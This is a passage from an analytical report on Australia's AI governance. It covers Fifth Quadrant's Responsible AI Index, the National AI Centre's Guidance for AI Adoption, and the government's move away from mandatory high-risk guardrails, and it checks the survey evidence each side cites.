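| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Assess who could be affected and give them ways to challenge decisions | 7, 10 |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | Screen AI uses for those that need more attention or are unacceptable | 2 |
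| 4. Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems and disclose their use | 6, 8, 9 |
| 5. Test and monitor | Ask suppliers for proof of testing, test before use, monitor afterwards and protect data | 3, 4 |
| 6. Maintain human control | Match oversight to the stakes and provide ways to override or shut down a system | 5 |

These first actions come from Foundations, a ten-page version for organisations in the early stages of using AI. In it, the National AI Centre separates them from "next steps" and tells readers they need not do everything at once. The other version, the 53-page Implementation practices, is for governance professionals and technical experts. *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), a guide to the change by the law firm Allens, recommends this version for organisations with mature governance, technical development capabilities or high-risk uses. Both versions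 come with templates for an AI policy and a register, and a risk-screening tool.

The longer version adds duties for developers, which the first Voluntary Standard had largely deferred. For example, developers of general-purpose AI should test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The longer version also covers retiring AI systems and keeping critical services running when an AI system fails, neither of which is among the Index's 45 practices. Fifth Quadrant now describes the Index as aligned with the Guidance, but it designed the 2025 questionnaire for the ten guardrails.

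According to the National AI Centre, the longer version includes every practice in the Voluntary Standard, and an appendix matches the old clauses with the new. The match is hard to check because the appendix cites clauses such as 2.4.2, 3.5.2 and 4.6.1, which do not exist in the October 2025 document and probably come from an earlier draft. The appendix also matches the clauses under the human control guardrail with accountability and monitoring, and none of them with the new practice on human control.

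The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has kept the Voluntary Standard online with a note that the Guidance "evolves" it. The National AI Centre said it made the change because it had promised to extend the Standard to developers, technology and governance had moved quickly, and most of the industry stakeholders it consulted wanted simpler advice, particularly for small and medium businesses. Experienced users had valued the original as a framework, which helps explain why the Centre kept a detailed version.

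### How the Guidance cites the Index

Unlike the Voluntary Standard, the Guidance cites the Index, but only in the longer version. The National AI Centre's account of how it developed the Guidance gives the results of its consultation, followed by three findings from the 2025 edition. The Centre started the revision in late 2024, months before the 2025 fieldwork, so those findings cannot have prompted it. They may have strengthened the case for a simpler version, since Fifth Quadrant's executive summary called for alternatives to the Voluntary Standard that suited smaller businesses.

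Of the three findings, only the rise of the Leading segment to 12% is accurate. The second finding, that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical performance while 29% had implemented relevant practices, uses a pair of figures from the 2024 edition that does not appear in the 2025 report. Repeating the 2024 calculation with the 2025 answers gives 80% and 29%, so the error is small, but the Centre presented old figures as new evidence that the gap "remains". It also described averages across eight questions as percentages of respondents, much as Husic had.

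For the third finding, the Centre wrote that confidence in responsible AI had declined among organisations with 20 to 99 employees. The 2025 report does not break down confidence by organisation size. The group's mean Index score did fall, from 42 to 40, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance in groups of 76 and 97 organisations. The mean score for organisations with 100 to 249 employees rose by two points.

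The errors have persisted. The law firm Maddocks repeated the 78% and 29% figures as results of the 2025 survey, and in July 2026 the copy on the National AI Centre's new website contained all three findings unchanged.

### No 2026 edition so far

Fifth Quadrant does not appear to have published or announced a 2026 edition. In June 2026, its survey page, *Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. A gap would not be unusual, because Fifth Quadrant did no fieldwork for the Index in 2023. The firm also runs a monthly survey of small and medium businesses for the National AI Centre, but that is a separate project.

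## Voluntary or mandatory guardrails, and what the Index can show

The Guidance for AI Adoption is voluntary, but for much of 2023 and 2024 the government was preparing legal obligations for high-risk uses of AI. It set out its proposals in September 2024 without citing the Index, and by December 2025 it had chosen to rely mainly on existing laws. In the debate over mandatory guardrails, the Index is relevant only to whether organisations adopt safeguards when no law requires them to.

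### How the government came to propose obligations

The government opened the debate on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. It wanted views on gaps in existing governance and on what else might be needed, according to the law firm Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023). The consultation ran until 4 August and drew more than 500 submissions. Individuals wrote over a fifth of them, according to the Australian Government's notice of the results.

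The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published on 17 January 2024, reported broad agreement among submissions that companies' voluntary commitments were "insufficient" for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred to amend existing laws or have regulators issue guidance on them, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act.

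The government promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, and also asked the National AI Centre to develop what became the Voluntary Standard. Businesses had told the government that they struggled to navigate the many existing frameworks and needed help turning principles into practical actions. The government did not present the Voluntary Standard as a replacement for obligations.

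### The measures that the Index also asks about

The interim response listed measures that the government might make compulsory in high-risk settings, under the headings of testing, transparency and accountability. The Index has covered seven of them, in nearly the same words, since its 2024 edition. Fieldwork for that edition began eight weeks after the interim response came out, and Fifth Quadrant may have taken the measures from it, although international codes from 2023 contain similar items. The table shows how many organisations had implemented each of the seven measures by 2025.

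| Measure in the interim response | Implemented, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Telling users when a system uses AI or content is AI-generated | 38% |
| Ongoing auditing and performance monitoring | 31% |
| Reporting security-related vulnerabilities | 28% |
| Sharing information on best practices for safety | 27% |
| Reporting publicly on limitations, capabilities and appropriate uses | 25% |
| Designated roles with responsibility for AI safety | 25% |
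| Training for developers and deployers | 24% |

Adoption of the measures that the government had considered making compulsory averaged 28%, compared with 32% for all 45 practices in the 2025 survey. However, the figures cover every AI user in the sample, and the government never proposed to impose these measures on organisations that used AI only for low-risk tasks.

### What the proposals paper counted as high risk

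In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the proposals paper released with the Voluntary Standard, the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave several reasons for legal obligations besides the weakness of voluntary commitments. Most existing laws deal with harm after it happens. Many also place duties on the organisations that use AI, even though only the developers may be able to fix the problem. People harmed by an opaque system can find it hard to prove what went wrong, even when the law gives them a right to redress.

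The Department did not propose a fixed list of high-risk uses. An organisation would instead consider the possible harm to:

- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, including through defamation, or something similarly significant;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

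It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software that scans CVs to decide who is suitable for a job would be high risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. The same technology could also be high risk in some uses but not others. Facial recognition could qualify if it determined access to a government service, but not if it unlocked the owner's phone.

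The Department treated general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, differently because no one can foresee all their uses. It proposed to apply the guardrails to all such models. Other countries develop most of the highly capable models, so the Department wanted Australia's rules to align with rules overseas.

### The three legal options

The Department asked for views on three ways to make the guardrails binding.

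| Option | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amend existing laws | Each agency adds guardrails to the laws it administers | Businesses and regulators already know these laws | Rules could differ between sectors and leave gaps |
| 2. Framework legislation | One law defines high risk and the guardrails, which bind only when other laws refer to them | The same definitions apply across the economy | Existing laws may not reach developers |
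| 3. An AI Act | One law imposes the guardrails directly, and an AI regulator enforces them where existing regulators do not | Coverage and enforcement are consistent, and developers are included | Duties could overlap with existing laws, and the regulator would take time and money to establish |

The Department did not recommend an option, though it wrote that the third would provide the most consistency. To limit overlap, it suggested that an existing law could take precedence where it met the standard of an AI Act, and that the government could expand an existing regulator instead of creating a new one.

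The paper cites neither the Index nor Fifth Quadrant, even though Husic publicised the 2024 results on the day the paper came out. The Department did use a University of Queensland survey to support its statement that the community expects governments to make AI safe, and a Human Technology Institute survey about workers' experience of AI. Neither survey was mainly about which safeguards organisations had adopted, which is the subject of the Index.

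The Department relied on submissions for its claim that voluntary compliance with the AI Ethics Principles was "no longer enough" in high-risk settings. Submitters choose to take part, so their agreement shows the views of interested groups but does not measure compliance. The Index could have added figures on adoption, but its headline results would not have shown whether the claim was right, because they cover AI users at all levels of risk.

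### How the government decided against an AI Act

The official advice that followed was divided. In November 2024, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses across the economy, in line with the third option. In its August 2025 interim report on data and digital technology, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, instead recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails until the government had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps.

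The National AI Plan of December 2025 was closer to the Commission's position, as the government chose to build on existing laws and regulators rather than go ahead with the ten mandatory guardrails. According to BABL AI's company blog post *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI*, Australia still had no comprehensive AI law in early 2026, and privacy reforms that would address harms from AI were under consideration.

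Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, explained the decision as a choice not to create a central AI authority, which he said would "end up duplicating a lot of the existing regulatory functions". He described AI as "a horizontal embedded in every single part of our economy", which one authority could not sensibly treat as a separate sector.

### The case on each side

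Charlton's argument is strongest where the harm depends on the setting. A regulator that already supervises lending knows what an unfair loan decision looks like, whether a person or a model made it. Relying on existing laws also lets the government proceed in steps and learn from early changes, an advantage the Department had itself listed for the first option.

But someone could oppose a central authority and still support mandatory guardrails, because two of the Department's three options relied on existing regulators and the third could have done so too. The Productivity Commission challenges mandatory guardrails more directly, arguing that the government should find the gaps before writing new duties to fill them. The proposals paper was vulnerable to this argument because it described gaps in general terms and did not report any results from the reviews of health, consumer and copyright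 law, which the government had only recently funded.

Supporters of obligations can reasonably reply that some gaps are visible without a full review. Suppose an employer buys software that rejects job applicants because its developer trained it on biased data. Discrimination law applies, but the applicant may not know that the employer used AI, and the employer may not know about the bias. The applicant's right to sue helps only if she discovers what happened, whereas requiring the developer to test the software before selling it could prevent the harm.

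The Human Technology Institute (HTI), one of the Responsible AI Network's expert partners, supported regulation when the interim response came out. In *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*, it argued that Australians would benefit from AI "only when there are clear regulatory safeguards in place". The institute did not see legal obligations as an alternative to the government's voluntary programme for business.

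The Index cannot show whether existing laws have gaps, because it does not examine the law. It does report that in 2025, 34% of organisations had sought legal advice on areas where AI might make them liable. Relying on existing law works best when organisations know what that law requires, and this figure suggests that many had not checked. Some may not have needed to, because they used AI only for simple internal tasks.

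### Whether organisations only need more time

Low adoption can be used to argue for either mandatory or voluntary guardrails. Supporters of obligations can point out that the average organisation had implemented about 12 of the 38 practices in 2024, despite five years of voluntary ethics principles. Those who favour guidance can answer that most of these organisations were new to AI and that the Voluntary Standard did not yet exist.

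The two most recent editions allow a rough test of the second answer. We calculate from the points awarded for plans that the average organisation in 2024 intended to implement about eight more practices within 12 months. If organisations had carried out their plans, the average for the same 38 practices should have risen from 12 to about 20, but it was 12.1 in Fifth Quadrant's next survey, about a year later.

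Organisations new to AI explain only part of the shortfall. About 23% of the 2025 sample were still introducing AI or had used it for less than a year. Even if they had implemented no practices, the average would have reached about 15 had the other 77% carried out the plans reported in 2024. The two surveys used different samples, so comparing them cannot show what any particular organisation did. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that adoption will rise if the government waits.

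It is also a reason to be cautious about the intentions respondents reported in 2025, when between 62% and 70% rated work on each of the ten guardrails as a high or very high priority for the next 12 months.

None of this shows that a law would work better. An organisation that dropped its plans because it lacked staff or expertise might also struggle to meet a legal duty, and might need help more than a penalty.

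A comparison between regulated and unregulated organisations would be more useful, but the Index allows only a rough one. The Department noted that financial firms already have many obligations that support the safe use of AI. Financial services were among the leading industries in the 2025 edition, but so were retail and media, which do not face the same supervision. Each group had about 50 or 60 organisations, and size and experience also affect the scores, so the industry results cannot isolate the effect of regulation.

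### What the 2025 analysis of high-risk use found

Fifth Quadrant came closest to the government's question with an analysis of high-risk use in the 2025 edition. It gave each of the 351 organisations already using AI one point for each of ten uses:

- four technologies: computer vision, AI agents, robotics and predictive analytics;
- three areas of work: recruitment, legal and compliance, and employee performance;
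- three customer applications: changing prices, recommending products and personalising services.

It then sorted the organisations into four groups by their total and compared their practices.

| | Very low (under 2) | Low (2 to 3) | Moderate (4 to 5) | High (6 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 88 | 94 | 82 | 87 |
| Mean Index score | 34 | 40 | 46 | 58 |
| Reviewed data and algorithms for bias | 30% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
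| Assessed impacts on stakeholders | 19% | 29% | 33% | 51% |
| Told stakeholders about AI use | 39% | 34% | 43% | 52% |
| Tested regularly and rigorously | 25% | 37% | 33% | 49% |
| Applied cybersecurity frameworks for AI | 20% | 22% | 35% | 41% |

Opponents of new obligations can point to the scores. No AI-specific law required these organisations to adopt most of the practices, yet those with the most AI uses on the list had adopted far more of the practices than those with the fewest. Fifth Quadrant took this pattern to suggest that mature organisations had the governance to deploy complex uses "safely" while others "appropriately" limited their exposure, although it did not measure safety or whether the limits were appropriate.

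Supporters of obligations can point to the same right-hand column, where about half of the organisations in the highest group had not assessed the impact of their AI or tested it regularly, and 59% had not applied cybersecurity frameworks designed for AI. These organisations scored well above the national average, but their untested systems could still harm people. The mandatory guardrails would have required risk assessment, testing and cybersecurity measures in high-risk settings.

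Both interpretations depend on the ten uses being high risk, and many would not be under the government's definition. Fifth Quadrant counted technologies regardless of their purpose, so an AI agent that books meeting rooms and a camera system that checks fruit for bruises each earn a point. The list also has no separate entries for several uses that the European Union treats as high risk, including exam marking, credit scoring and the control of water or electricity supplies. Recruitment and employee performance are the closest matches to the Department's examples, but even their risk depends on whether AI influences decisions about people.

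Another problem is that Fifth Quadrant did not publish the rating an organisation needed to earn a point for each of the six uses outside the technology category. Respondents rated how much they used AI for each purpose from 0 to 10, and at least 81% reported moderate use or more in every case. If moderate use had earned a point, the average total would have been about six, but more than half of the organisations scored below four. The threshold must therefore have been higher, so an organisation that used AI moderately to screen job applicants could appear in the "very low" group.

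The total score also partly reflects how widely an organisation uses AI. Organisations in the highest-scoring group used about five types of AI on average, compared with two in the lowest, and more of them had at least four years' experience (32% against 15%). Wider use and longer experience could raise an organisation's score without any deliberate effort to match safeguards to risk. An organisation that tests its customer chatbot, for example, counts as testing its AI even if it has never tested its recruitment software. To separate deliberate effort from the effects of wider use and experience, Fifth Quadrant would need to compare organisations of similar size and experience, and ask whether each safeguard covered the system that created the risk.

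Mandatory guardrails could have produced some of this missing evidence, because organisations would have had to keep records on each high-risk system and assess it before putting it on the market. The Department left open whether developers could do these assessments themselves, so the results might not have been independent. But regulators could have asked to see the records, which Fifth Quadrant has no power to do.
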